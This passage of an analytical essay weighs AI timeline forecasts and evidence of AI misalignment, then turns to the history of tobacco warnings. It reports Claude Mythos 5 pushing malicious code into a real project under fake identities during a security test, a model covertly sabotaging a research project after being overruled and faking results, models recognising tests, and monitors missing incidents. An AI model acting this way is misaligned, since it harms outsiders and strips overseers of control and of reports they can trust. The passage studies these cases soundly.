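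METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an agent succeeds half the time at every two-hour task. It also does not mean that the agent can work alone for two hours.

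The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) added that the doubling time might have shortened to four months in 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November 2026 the doubling time was about 3.6 months and the best public models had reached a horizon of 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

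Those figures allow only a rough test of the trend, because METR changed the tasks. Starting from one hour in March 2025, the long-run trend of doubling every seven months gives about 7 hours by November 2026. Doubling every four months, which METR had offered only as a possibility, gives 32 hours. The first figure was too low by a factor of almost four, and the second was close.

People who tried to improve on the trend had mixed success. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled finding some arguments for very fast progress fairly compelling. Those arguments suggested that the horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, more than three times GPT-5's. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who later joined METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. By March a new model had reached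 about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged the January forecast much too conservative. In November METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, close to that forecast.

Cotra reconsidered the January forecast on the basis of a very noisy measurement. METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the new model, so the 95% confidence interval for its 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Someone who applied shrinkage to that estimate would have revised the forecast less.

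### How the AI 2027 model worked

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, included a model of when AI would take over programming. One version extended METR's trend. The forecasters chose ranges they considered plausible for three quantities: the current time horizon, the horizon an AI would need to replace the best human programmers, and the time each doubling would take. A computer repeatedly drew a value from each range and calculated a date, producing a spread of dates. A second version started from AI's progress on a set of research tasks and added time for the gaps between those tasks and real work. Both versions allowed for AI speeding up its own development.

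The most important choice was the shape of the curve. The forecast gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. The table shows how much this matters, using a simplified calculation that starts from an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours in April 2026 and counts a year of work as 2,000 hours. The two rows use the values that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and co-wrote the scenario, held before and after he revised them that month.

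| Horizon needed, and length of the first doubling | Every doubling takes equally long | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years of work, 5.5 months | late 2031 | mid-2029 |
| 1 year of work, 4 months | late 2029 | mid-2028 |

In June 2025 titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which objected, among other things, that the forecast had little evidence for its accelerating curve. That curve makes the horizon infinite at a fixed date. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months.

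titotal also objected that the starting point hardly affects the answer. In the bottom right cell of the table, suppose that AI could manage only 1.5-second tasks in April 2026 instead of 1.5-hour ones. The date would move back by less than ten months, although the AI would be 3,600 times further from the goal. With equal doublings, it would move back by almost four years. A model that gives nearly the same date for such different facts has mostly assumed its conclusion.

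titotal also noticed that a graph the authors had shared did not match their model. The authors later acknowledged the error and built a new model. By August 2026 they had accepted much of the wider criticism too. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, called the reliance on time horizons a method with "huge weaknesses". They wrote that nobody knows which horizon amounts to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one does, and that people disagree strongly about whether the trend will accelerate. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

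### What the scenario got right and wrong

A weak model can still come with good predictions, and AI 2027 contained many that people could check. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. They raised this to about 75% in July 2026, when more data had come in. These were some of the results:

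| Subject | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue, at its latest rate | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| OpenAI reaches a valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| AI agents as personal assistants | On sale but little used | Much as described |
| Speed-up of AI research from AI | Rising through 2025 | Behind the scenario |

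The authors graded their own work, but they published all the predictions and outcomes, so others can check the grades. One grade depends heavily on whether the prediction is taken from the April 2025 model or from the faulty graph. The 80% time horizon grew at about the pace of a central run of the model (1.04 times as fast), but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph.

Kokotajlo also wrote a 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes as a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the next four years. That is a good sign for his forecasting, but a weaker one than it seems, because people remember the old scenarios that came true and forget the rest. AI 2027 is a fairer test because it was famous before anyone knew how it would turn out. Its boldest prediction, that AI would go from automating coding to superintelligence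 during 2027, can't be judged yet.

### How the authors' dates moved

The authors' forecasts moved later after the scenario appeared, then earlier again. The table gives their median dates for two milestones. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher", the more demanding milestone, is an AI so capable that the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

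| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | about the end of 2028 | later than Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave several reasons for the change in April. METR had released a larger set of tasks, and new models had continued the fast trend on it. Kokotajlo had also cut the horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. Others can check METR's measurements, but the shorter horizon is Kokotajlo's own judgement. The table in the previous part shows that both matter a great deal.

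In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues hardly changed their dates and became somewhat more confident in them. They made their largest change three months later, after METR studied Anthropic and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR said anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the fastest version of their August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a factor that large by November.

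All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at nearly all mental tasks before 2028. Several methods support the forecast. Extending recent trends in different ways gives dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Their old model, restricted to runs that matched a speed-up of 1.7, gives a median date of February 2027.

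These results are less independent than they look, because several of them use METR's estimate. The last method also treats that estimate as exact. If the true value were at the bottom of METR's range, the speed-up from AI would be only about 1.2. Lifland and colleagues assume the same figure for May 2026, so there would have been no acceleration since then. The method keeps only the runs that reach 1.7, which are the fastest ones, but the other runs should keep some weight because the estimate is noisy. When the authors also required the runs to match 1.2 in May, the forecast date moved later. METR's estimate should still shorten almost anyone's forecast somewhat, since it was so improbable on the slower views.

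Other forecasters expect much slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May, before METR's study of Anthropic. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as a system on sale that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming the panel does agree, the median expert expected the system in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

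The same panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR measured an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 3.1 hours, so most of the growth both groups expected by December had happened by 8 May.

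The next two years could discredit the panel's forecast much more than the AI Futures Project's. The panel gave almost no chance to AI outperforming top experts at nearly everything before 2028, so its forecast will look very poor if that happens. If it doesn't happen, that will count much less against the AI Futures Project. A forecaster who gave the event a 50% chance also gave a 50% chance to its absence, compared with about 100% from someone who ruled the event out, so its absence would favor the second forecaster by only two to one.

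### The trial in which AI slowed programmers down

In July 2025, when many programmers were reporting large gains from AI, METR published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a randomised trial by Joel Becker, Nate Rush and two colleagues. They recruited 16 developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. The developers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, such as bugs to fix, which took about two hours on average. A computer then decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each task. Without random assignment, developers would have chosen AI for the tasks that suit it, and nobody could have separated the effect of the tool from that of the task.

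The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks on which they were allowed to use AI actually took 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The trial is a strong argument for rigorous evidence, because the developers were wrong about the direction of the effect, and collecting more of their testimonials would not have revealed the error. It also gives a reason to discount one method in the November timelines update, that of extrapolating AI company employees' own reports of how much AI helps them. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that such reports may be too optimistic.

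The result applied to a narrow case, in which developers who knew their projects extremely well used tools from early 2025. It therefore did not contradict the time-horizon trend. METR measures that trend on self-contained tasks and compares the AI with someone new to the work, such as a recent hire, who lacks the knowledge that made these developers fast.

METR tried to repeat the trial with tools from late 2025. According to Planned Obsolescence, developers had come to dislike working without AI so much that some dropped out and others changed which tasks they worked on. Random assignment can't correct for tasks that never enter the trial. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them but not speed up the rest. AI would save this developer 25% of their time. If they keep the five that AI speeds up out of the trial because they might have to do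 them without it, the trial will find no effect.

The refusals are evidence that the tools had improved, since people are less willing to give up a tool that helps them. But developers in the first trial believed that AI was saving them time when it was not. In early 2026, the rigorous evidence on whether AI sped up experienced programmers was about old tools, and the evidence about new ones was weak. Although the first trial was sound, it would have been a mistake to quote its 19% figure as a fact about current AI.

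### Whether the trend applies to real work

Some critics of the time-horizon trend doubt its statistics. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The speed of the trend is therefore more reliable than the number of hours given for any one model.

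Equal steps on the chart may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model's time horizon could rise quickly from 3 minutes to 30 without the model having improved much.

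A larger doubt is whether success on METR's tasks carries over to work that a computer can't grade. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks whether it works. In November METR included some tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff thought none of the AI evaluations the models designed were useful, and that the models scored philosophical arguments worse than people did. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* likewise found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can train models on automatically checked answers.

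*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizon in the AI 2027 scenario was 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's.

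How much this matters depends on whether the gap is stable. If it stays at 33-fold, which is about five doublings, real work would lag behind the benchmark by about a year and a half at one doubling every 3.6 months. That would push back the forecast dates without changing the forecast growth rate. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, the benchmark will become a steadily worse guide to real work. Four months of data from one company is not enough to establish that the gap is widening, and METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests the opposite.

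### From capability to catastrophe

People who expected rapid progress can fairly claim that events have supported them, and those who dismissed their models for lacking academic approval would have been badly prepared for 2026. This is evidence for the first of Hadshar's four steps, that AI becomes capable enough to pose the risk. It has little bearing on whether capable systems will have harmful goals or whether people will fail to stop them. In the tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy did not correlate with their views on extinction.

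Skill at forecasting AI capabilities also may not transfer to estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe. People who forecast capabilities find out within months how wrong they were. In under two years, Kokotajlo and Lifland had a faulty graph corrected, replaced a model, learned that their scenario had predicted progress that was too fast, and then learned that their next model had predicted progress that was too slow. Nobody who estimates the chance of a catastrophe has had any such correction, so someone could be very good at forecasting capabilities and still have undetected errors in their catastrophe estimates.

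## What experiments and incidents now show

In 2023 the main reasons to expect AI systems to use their abilities against people's wishes were theoretical. Since then, models in experiments have deceived the people overseeing them, and in 2026 AI agents attacked people and organisations that had nothing to do with their tasks. People now disagree about why the systems did this and how much their behaviour reveals about far more capable systems.

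### The evidence in 2023

Hadshar found strong evidence for specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal wording of its goal without doing what its designers wanted. OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent drove in circles, crashing and catching fire, because this earned more points than finishing. A more serious case was a healthcare screening system in use in 2019, which predicted how much patients' care would cost instead of how ill they were. Because Black patients had less access to care, the system rated them as less sick than they were. None of the known cases was catastrophic. A wrong goal could cause a catastrophe only if it looked right long enough for someone to deploy the system where the stakes were high.

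The evidence was thinner for goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it in new situations. In one demonstration, researchers trained an agent on mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. Hadshar found no case that had harmed anyone outside a demonstration. Researchers also couldn't tell whether such an agent had a goal at all, because they could observe only its behaviour, and a habit of moving up and right would look the same.

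Hadshar found mathematical proofs and a few toy experiments on power-seeking, but no convincing real-world case. Language models sometimes generated statements about wanting to avoid shutdown, and larger models did so more often. But they may have been repeating ideas from their training text, and such statements don't show that a model would act to avoid shutdown.

Several of the researchers Hadshar interviewed relied mainly on conceptual arguments, and one expected power-seeking to appear only once systems were more goal-directed. That explanation for the missing evidence could have become an excuse that no observation could disprove, but it also implied that cases should start to appear as systems improved.

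### The comparison with ape-language research

In the 1970s, psychologists taught chimpanzees to sign and reported remarkable anecdotes. One chimpanzee, Washoe, signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied videos of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of Nim's signs copied what a teacher had just signed.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare this episode with research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a system's makers did not intend. They object that the AI research relies heavily on anecdotes, such as a single striking transcript, and that many experiments lack controls to rule out other explanations. They also object that researchers often describe models in mental terms, such as "wants" or "pretends", which assumes an explanation the researchers still have to establish.

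These objections lower a study's likelihood ratio, but they don't make its observations false. Washoe did make the two signs, and the dispute was about why she made them. If a model copies a blackmail plot from its training text, the victim still receives the threat, but the threat is weaker evidence that the model has a lasting goal of its own.

In November 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, called tests for misalignment "still nascent". It explained that an alignment test has to establish what a model will do when it has the opportunity, whereas a capability test has to establish only what it can do.

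### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026 such an opportunity arose by accident while UK AISI was testing how well several models could break into simulated computer networks. The institute had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual transfers of data out of its systems.

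The institute then reviewed 122 runs of the test by seven models. It found 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, in 10 of the runs, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that such actions affected real people and organisations in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs.

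In the worst run, the instructions mistakenly ruled out the route the test's designers had intended. Mythos 5 tried permitted methods, failed, and wrongly concluded that an unrelated open-source project would give it a way in. It submitted malicious code to the project and posed as a human to press for its approval. When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, the model created another false identity to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code. The model was still pressing the maintainers when its budget for the run ran out. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

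The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks entirely unsurprising, given the internet access and the disabled filters. Those conditions matter for estimating how often ordinary users would see such behaviour, but they explain the behaviour itself less well. A filter blocks an attack that a model has already attempted, and a model that stayed within the limits of its task would not have needed one.

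A better objection is that the model may have thought everyone involved was part of the exercise. Its instructions described a simulated network, and it called the project's maintainers "personas". In August the institute said it could not yet be certain "to what extent [the model] believed it was in a fictional test scenario", as quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*.

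### What happened when researchers replayed it

AISI and Anthropic both tested this objection by replaying the incident without real internet access. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's method. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their full history with a summary and continue from it. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then added up to 16 clarifications that stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. Another AI model simulated the results of whatever Mythos 5 did next.

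Anthropic restarted the run from several points and edited the transcript. The table combines AISI's results with Anthropic's, which come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

| Where the replay began | What the researchers changed | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | Nothing | Began the attack in 83% of replays |
| Before the attack | Its own earlier reasoning now noted that real people might be harmed | Began the attack in 13% |
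| During the attack | Nothing | Stopped in 2% |
| During the attack | The transcript now showed that the developers were real | Stopped in 5% |
| Just before submitting the code | 16 clarifications about the maintainer | Continued in all 25 replays |
| Just before submitting the code | The same, plus a section saying not to attack | Continued in 3 of 25 |

If the model attacked only because it thought the maintainer was simulated, correcting that mistake should have stopped it. Once the attack had started, the correction made almost no difference. Before the attack, Anthropic's edit made a large difference, though it may have worked by making the model think about harm rather than by changing its view of what was real. The exercise objection may therefore partly explain why the attack began, but not why the model continued. Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum" builds up.

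Mythos 5 also condemned the attack when the researchers asked about it directly. After about four clarifications, it usually answered that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the task. When the researchers let it resume work from the same summary, it attacked anyway. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often attacked in circumstances where they said that doing so would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all of them Anthropic's, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

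This inconsistency is evidence against a simple scheming explanation. A model that was hiding a plan would have had reason to protect it, for example by insisting that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 instead gave the answer that counted against its own actions. The researchers suggest that its safety training may work better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks, which would be misgeneralization. They could not confirm this without details of the training.

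They also think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning". They identified 15 kinds of bad argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, for instance, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such files. Every bad argument supported the conclusion that would let the attack go ahead. Mythos 5 also made more bad arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability probably doesn't explain them.

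Summerfield's criticism applies most strongly to this part of the study. The researchers knew that the maintainer was real, so they would have noticed bad arguments for the false conclusion more easily than bad arguments for the true one. A better control would be a scenario in which the model could finish its task only by concluding that someone was real. If the model then erred toward concluding that the person was real, motivated reasoning would be a much better explanation than a general tendency to suspect simulations.

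The rest of the replay study does well on anecdotes and controls. It began with one alarming transcript, but the researchers then ran 225 replays for each of ten models and varied the number of clarifications from none to 16. Models continued the attack, or prepared to, in 42% of the replays. But all the replays started from Mythos 5's summary, so another model may have continued an attack it would never have started. Every replay was also a simulation, so any model that suspected this was right. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, out of the main comparison because it suspected this so often.

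### How common the behaviour is

Järviniemi and colleagues created 100 simulated security exercises to find out whether models would begin such attacks themselves. Each exercise started with a summary of failed attempts to solve it. The researchers counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
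| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |

The July incident was therefore not a fluke, though models differ greatly. Mythos 5's result also casts doubt on how well tests before release predict behaviour afterwards. In its own tests, Anthropic had rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, yet Opus 4.8 attempted this kind of attack far less often. Part of the gap may exist only because Opus 4.8 ran out of memory in 153 of its 200 runs and might have gone further with more. In June, Anthropic (2026) had also corrected its description of the model's alignment risk from "low" to "very low". Even an attack that harmed nobody is a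 reason to trust such statements about overall risk less, though it does not refute them.

The low figures for Anthropic's newer models are harder to interpret. Anthropic found a similar improvement in its replays, where newer models began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time. XenoSpectrum reports that the company thinks better training may have contributed. But AISI can't rule out that the newer models recognised they were in an alignment test. They mentioned that possibility while working much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs.

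Suppose a model that had really improved would pass such a test 95% of the time, and one that had only learned to recognise tests would pass 80% of the time. A pass would then favour real improvement by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. GPT-6 Astra has the opposite problem, because it stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it might behave better when it thinks the consequences are real.

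Searches of past transcripts suggest that serious cases are rare, though models may have recognised some of those situations as tests too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which the company's models could have reached the internet. The search found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, or about one in 47,000. Anthropic later found a fourth case, then searched about 481 million transcripts, including ones from training and from tests unrelated to security, and found nothing else as severe.

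The contrast with nine runs in 43 is partly due to a difference in opportunity. AISI gave a very capable model a hard task with internet access and, in some runs, faulty instructions. In most of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts, the model had far less reason or opportunity to misbehave. Anthropic's search may also have missed cases. It relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had picked out, and AISI notes that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed one of the known incidents because the model's bad reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

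The four incidents are weaker evidence about motives than the one at AISI. All of them occurred in tests built by a single partner, in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access. It was reasonable for Claude to believe this, at least at first. By contrast, AISI's researchers say they never told the agents to stay off the internet, and some of Mythos 5's targets were people it had good reason to think were real.

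### Experiments on motives

Incidents show what a model did under real conditions, but experiments are better for finding out why. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) follow up their earlier experiments, in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. In one new scenario, an agent at an AI company works on a fictional research project that will remove a model's ability to report on its own internal states. Messages in the agent's files show that it has already objected twice and that its manager has overruled it.

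Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the project in 19 of 20 runs. In 11 of these it did so secretly, for example by making a training run look successful when it had changed nothing. Of the 11 other models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, in one run. Most of the others sometimes blocked or altered the work without permission but told the team.

Lynch and colleagues publish all 240 transcripts and warn that they searched for failures and adjusted the scenario to particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only 20 Gemini runs, the 95% confidence interval for its rate of covert sabotage is about 34% to 74%. The scenario also supplied the motive, which is a larger problem. Gemini read messages saying that it had objected to the project, and then acted as an agent with that history might act. A control group without those messages would help show whether the model already had the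 goal or took on a role suggested by the files. The experiment is good evidence that a model can sabotage research and conceal it, but weak evidence that it would do so for reasons of its own.

A July 2026 experiment by Højmark and colleagues, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, addressed the origin of goals more directly (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026). Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding actions that a grader scores highly. The model might learn to do what its users want, or to get high scores from the grader. Both usually lead to the same behaviour, so watching an ordinary model does not show which one it learned.

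The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, which had included no safety training, and taught them that the grader wanted one thing and that users or developers wanted another. Later versions did what the grader wanted more often. Because the earlier versions serve as a comparison, the experiment answers the complaint about missing controls better than a collection of transcripts could. "Reward-seeking" here describes only which instruction a model follows, so using the term requires no claim about what the model feels or wants. However, the experiment covers one training run of an older model, and the researchers had to create the conflict artificially.

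The result makes it more plausible that, as AISI guessed, Mythos 5's training favoured reasoning that leads to a completed task, whether or not the reasoning is sound. But nobody has shown that the same process produced the July attack.

### How the earlier predictions have done

Hadshar's review contains or discusses most of the predictions in the table. The fifth prediction comes from a popular version of the argument, in which a machine takes its instructions too literally, and more careful versions never relied on that prediction.

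| Prediction | Result by late 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Systems will pursue a task in ways its designers would reject | Borne out | Attacks on outsiders to complete a security exercise |
| Systems will know when people are testing them | Largely borne out | Newer models often recognise alignment tests |
| Good behaviour learned in training will fail to carry over to some new situations | Probably borne out | Mythos 5 condemned the attack when asked and continued it when working |
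| Systems will seek access and resources as a means to other goals | Partly borne out | False identities and attempted break-ins, but only for the task in hand |
| Systems will do harm because they don't understand what people object to | Failed for these models | Mythos 5 could usually explain what was wrong with the attack |
| More capable systems will misbehave more | Mixed | Attack rates rose across OpenAI's models, but rose and then fell across Anthropic's |
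| Systems will keep the same unintended goal across many situations | Little support so far | Behaviour depended heavily on the setting and the wording |
| Systems will behave well until they are strong enough to resist correction | Untested | Models can recognise tests, but nobody has shown that they use this to protect a long-term goal |
| Systems will gain power that people cannot take back | Untested | No system has come close |

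Whether the July attack counts as misaligned power-seeking depends on the definition. Hadshar uses Carlsmith's, which requires active efforts to "gain and maintain power" in unintended ways because of a problem with the system's objectives. Mythos 5 tried to gain access that nobody had intended it to have. But it showed no sign of seeking to keep that access after the exercise, and it was pursuing the goal it had been given.

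A supporter of the conceptual argument can fairly reply that this is the mechanism the theory describes. Access is useful for almost any goal, so even an ordinary task can give an agent a reason to seek it. The incident makes this mechanism harder to dismiss as science fiction. But the dangerous version of the argument also depends on agents having goals that last beyond one task, and the incidents provide little evidence of those.

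### What this suggests about far more capable systems

How much the new evidence counts depends on the claim being tested. Suppose someone had claimed that safety training limited attacks on outsiders to one run in 1,000, even in difficult tests with the filters off. If that were true, attacks in nine of 43 runs would have been practically impossible, so the incident refutes the claim almost by itself.

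The claim that matters for catastrophe is that far more capable future systems, trained in similar ways, would seek power against their makers' intentions. If that is true, behaviour like Mythos 5's was very likely to have appeared by now, with a probability of perhaps 90%. But it could easily have appeared even if the claim is false, with a probability of perhaps 30% to 60%. Companies and institutes ran an enormous number of tests, often with safeguards off, and looked hard for failures. Early products also often have faults that their makers later fix.

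These figures are judgements, and they give a likelihood ratio between 1.5 and 3. That would raise a prior probability of 10% for the claim to between 14% and 25%, and one of 50% to between 60% and 75%. The change should be larger for someone who had confidently expected safety training to prevent such behaviour, and close to zero for someone who thinks it was almost certain to appear anyway.

That ratio is for the whole body of evidence, and applying it again for each incident would be a mistake because the incidents, and the studies of them, are not independent. The models come from a few companies with similar training methods, and most of the serious cases occurred in security tests. Anthropic and AISI analysed the same transcript and discussed their findings with each other, and AISI used one of Anthropic's models to run its simulations and classify the results.

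How far this behaviour carries over to more capable systems depends partly on why some models did not attack. When Opus 5 and the newer Anthropic models held back, their written reasoning mainly cited harm or the limits of the task, whereas Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. If that reasoning accurately records why the models stopped, GPT-5.5's score of 0% is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a more capable model would overcome many of those obstacles. A more capable model might also be better at telling a real person from a simulated one, but Mythos 5 continued even when it had that information.

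Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's current models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour in all situations and that nobody has noticed. The company lists several limits to this argument, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that their tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. The incidents are compatible with the report's conclusion, because the failures they revealed depended on the situation. They give less reason for confidence about later models, for which both limits matter more.

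The effect on the probability of a catastrophe is smaller still. Suppose each of Hadshar's four steps starts at 50%, and we assign the new evidence a ratio of 2 for both the step about conflicting goals and the step about power-seeking. Those two steps rise to about 67%, and the probability of all four rises from about 6% to 11%. These cases add almost no support for the last step, in which people permanently lose control. In July an outside developer recognised the malicious code and a maintainer rejected it, which is some evidence that people can stop today's agents but very little evidence that they could stop much more capable ones.

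## How past warnings turned out

Experiments on today's AI systems provide little evidence about far more capable ones, so people also argue from history. Those who want early action cite smoking and climate change, where governments acted late, while those who want to wait for stronger evidence cite warnings of harms that never happened.

### Tobacco

Studies linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in the early 1950s. In 1954 an American Cancer Society study found that smokers had a 52% higher death rate. These studies observed people who had chosen to smoke, so a critic could suggest that something else about smokers caused the deaths. Nobody could ethically assign people to smoke for decades, but several teams kept finding the same link. In 1964, after a 14-month review, a committee advising the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. *Blowing Smoke*, from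 the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, recounts that the committee also said the hazard warranted "appropriate remedial action".

Time reported that at a hearing on warning labels that year, the cigarette companies' defenders did not dispute the medical finding but argued from economic necessity. The demands for more proof came in 1965, when a cancer doctor quoted by Casper and colleagues told Congress to take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". The chairman of the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds told senators that any caution notice should reflect the "lack of definitive clinical and laboratory scientific evidence", according to the Cry Wolf Project. Yet *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that tobacco companies' own research had confirmed the harm. From 1966 cigarette packs carried a one-line warning that smoking "may be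 hazardous to your health". According to the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy, the industry reportedly accepted this weak label because the same law barred regulators from requiring warnings in advertisements.

It is hard to say how much harm the delay did. ASH (1969), a newspaper advertisement against cigarette commercials, estimated that smoking killed 300,000 Americans a year. That is a campaigner's figure, and no policy would have prevented all of those deaths. If stronger rules would eventually have prevented 5% of them, each year of delay led to about 15,000 deaths. People did respond to information. The National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health* cites surveys in which the share of Americans who believed smoking causes cancer rose from 44% in 1958 to 78% in 1968.

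By 1965, the evidence that smoking was harmful had passed any reasonable threshold for action, so the history of tobacco is a weaker argument against having such a threshold than it seems. It is a better argument against accepting only randomised trials as evidence and against letting an industry decide when the proof is sufficient.

### Climate change

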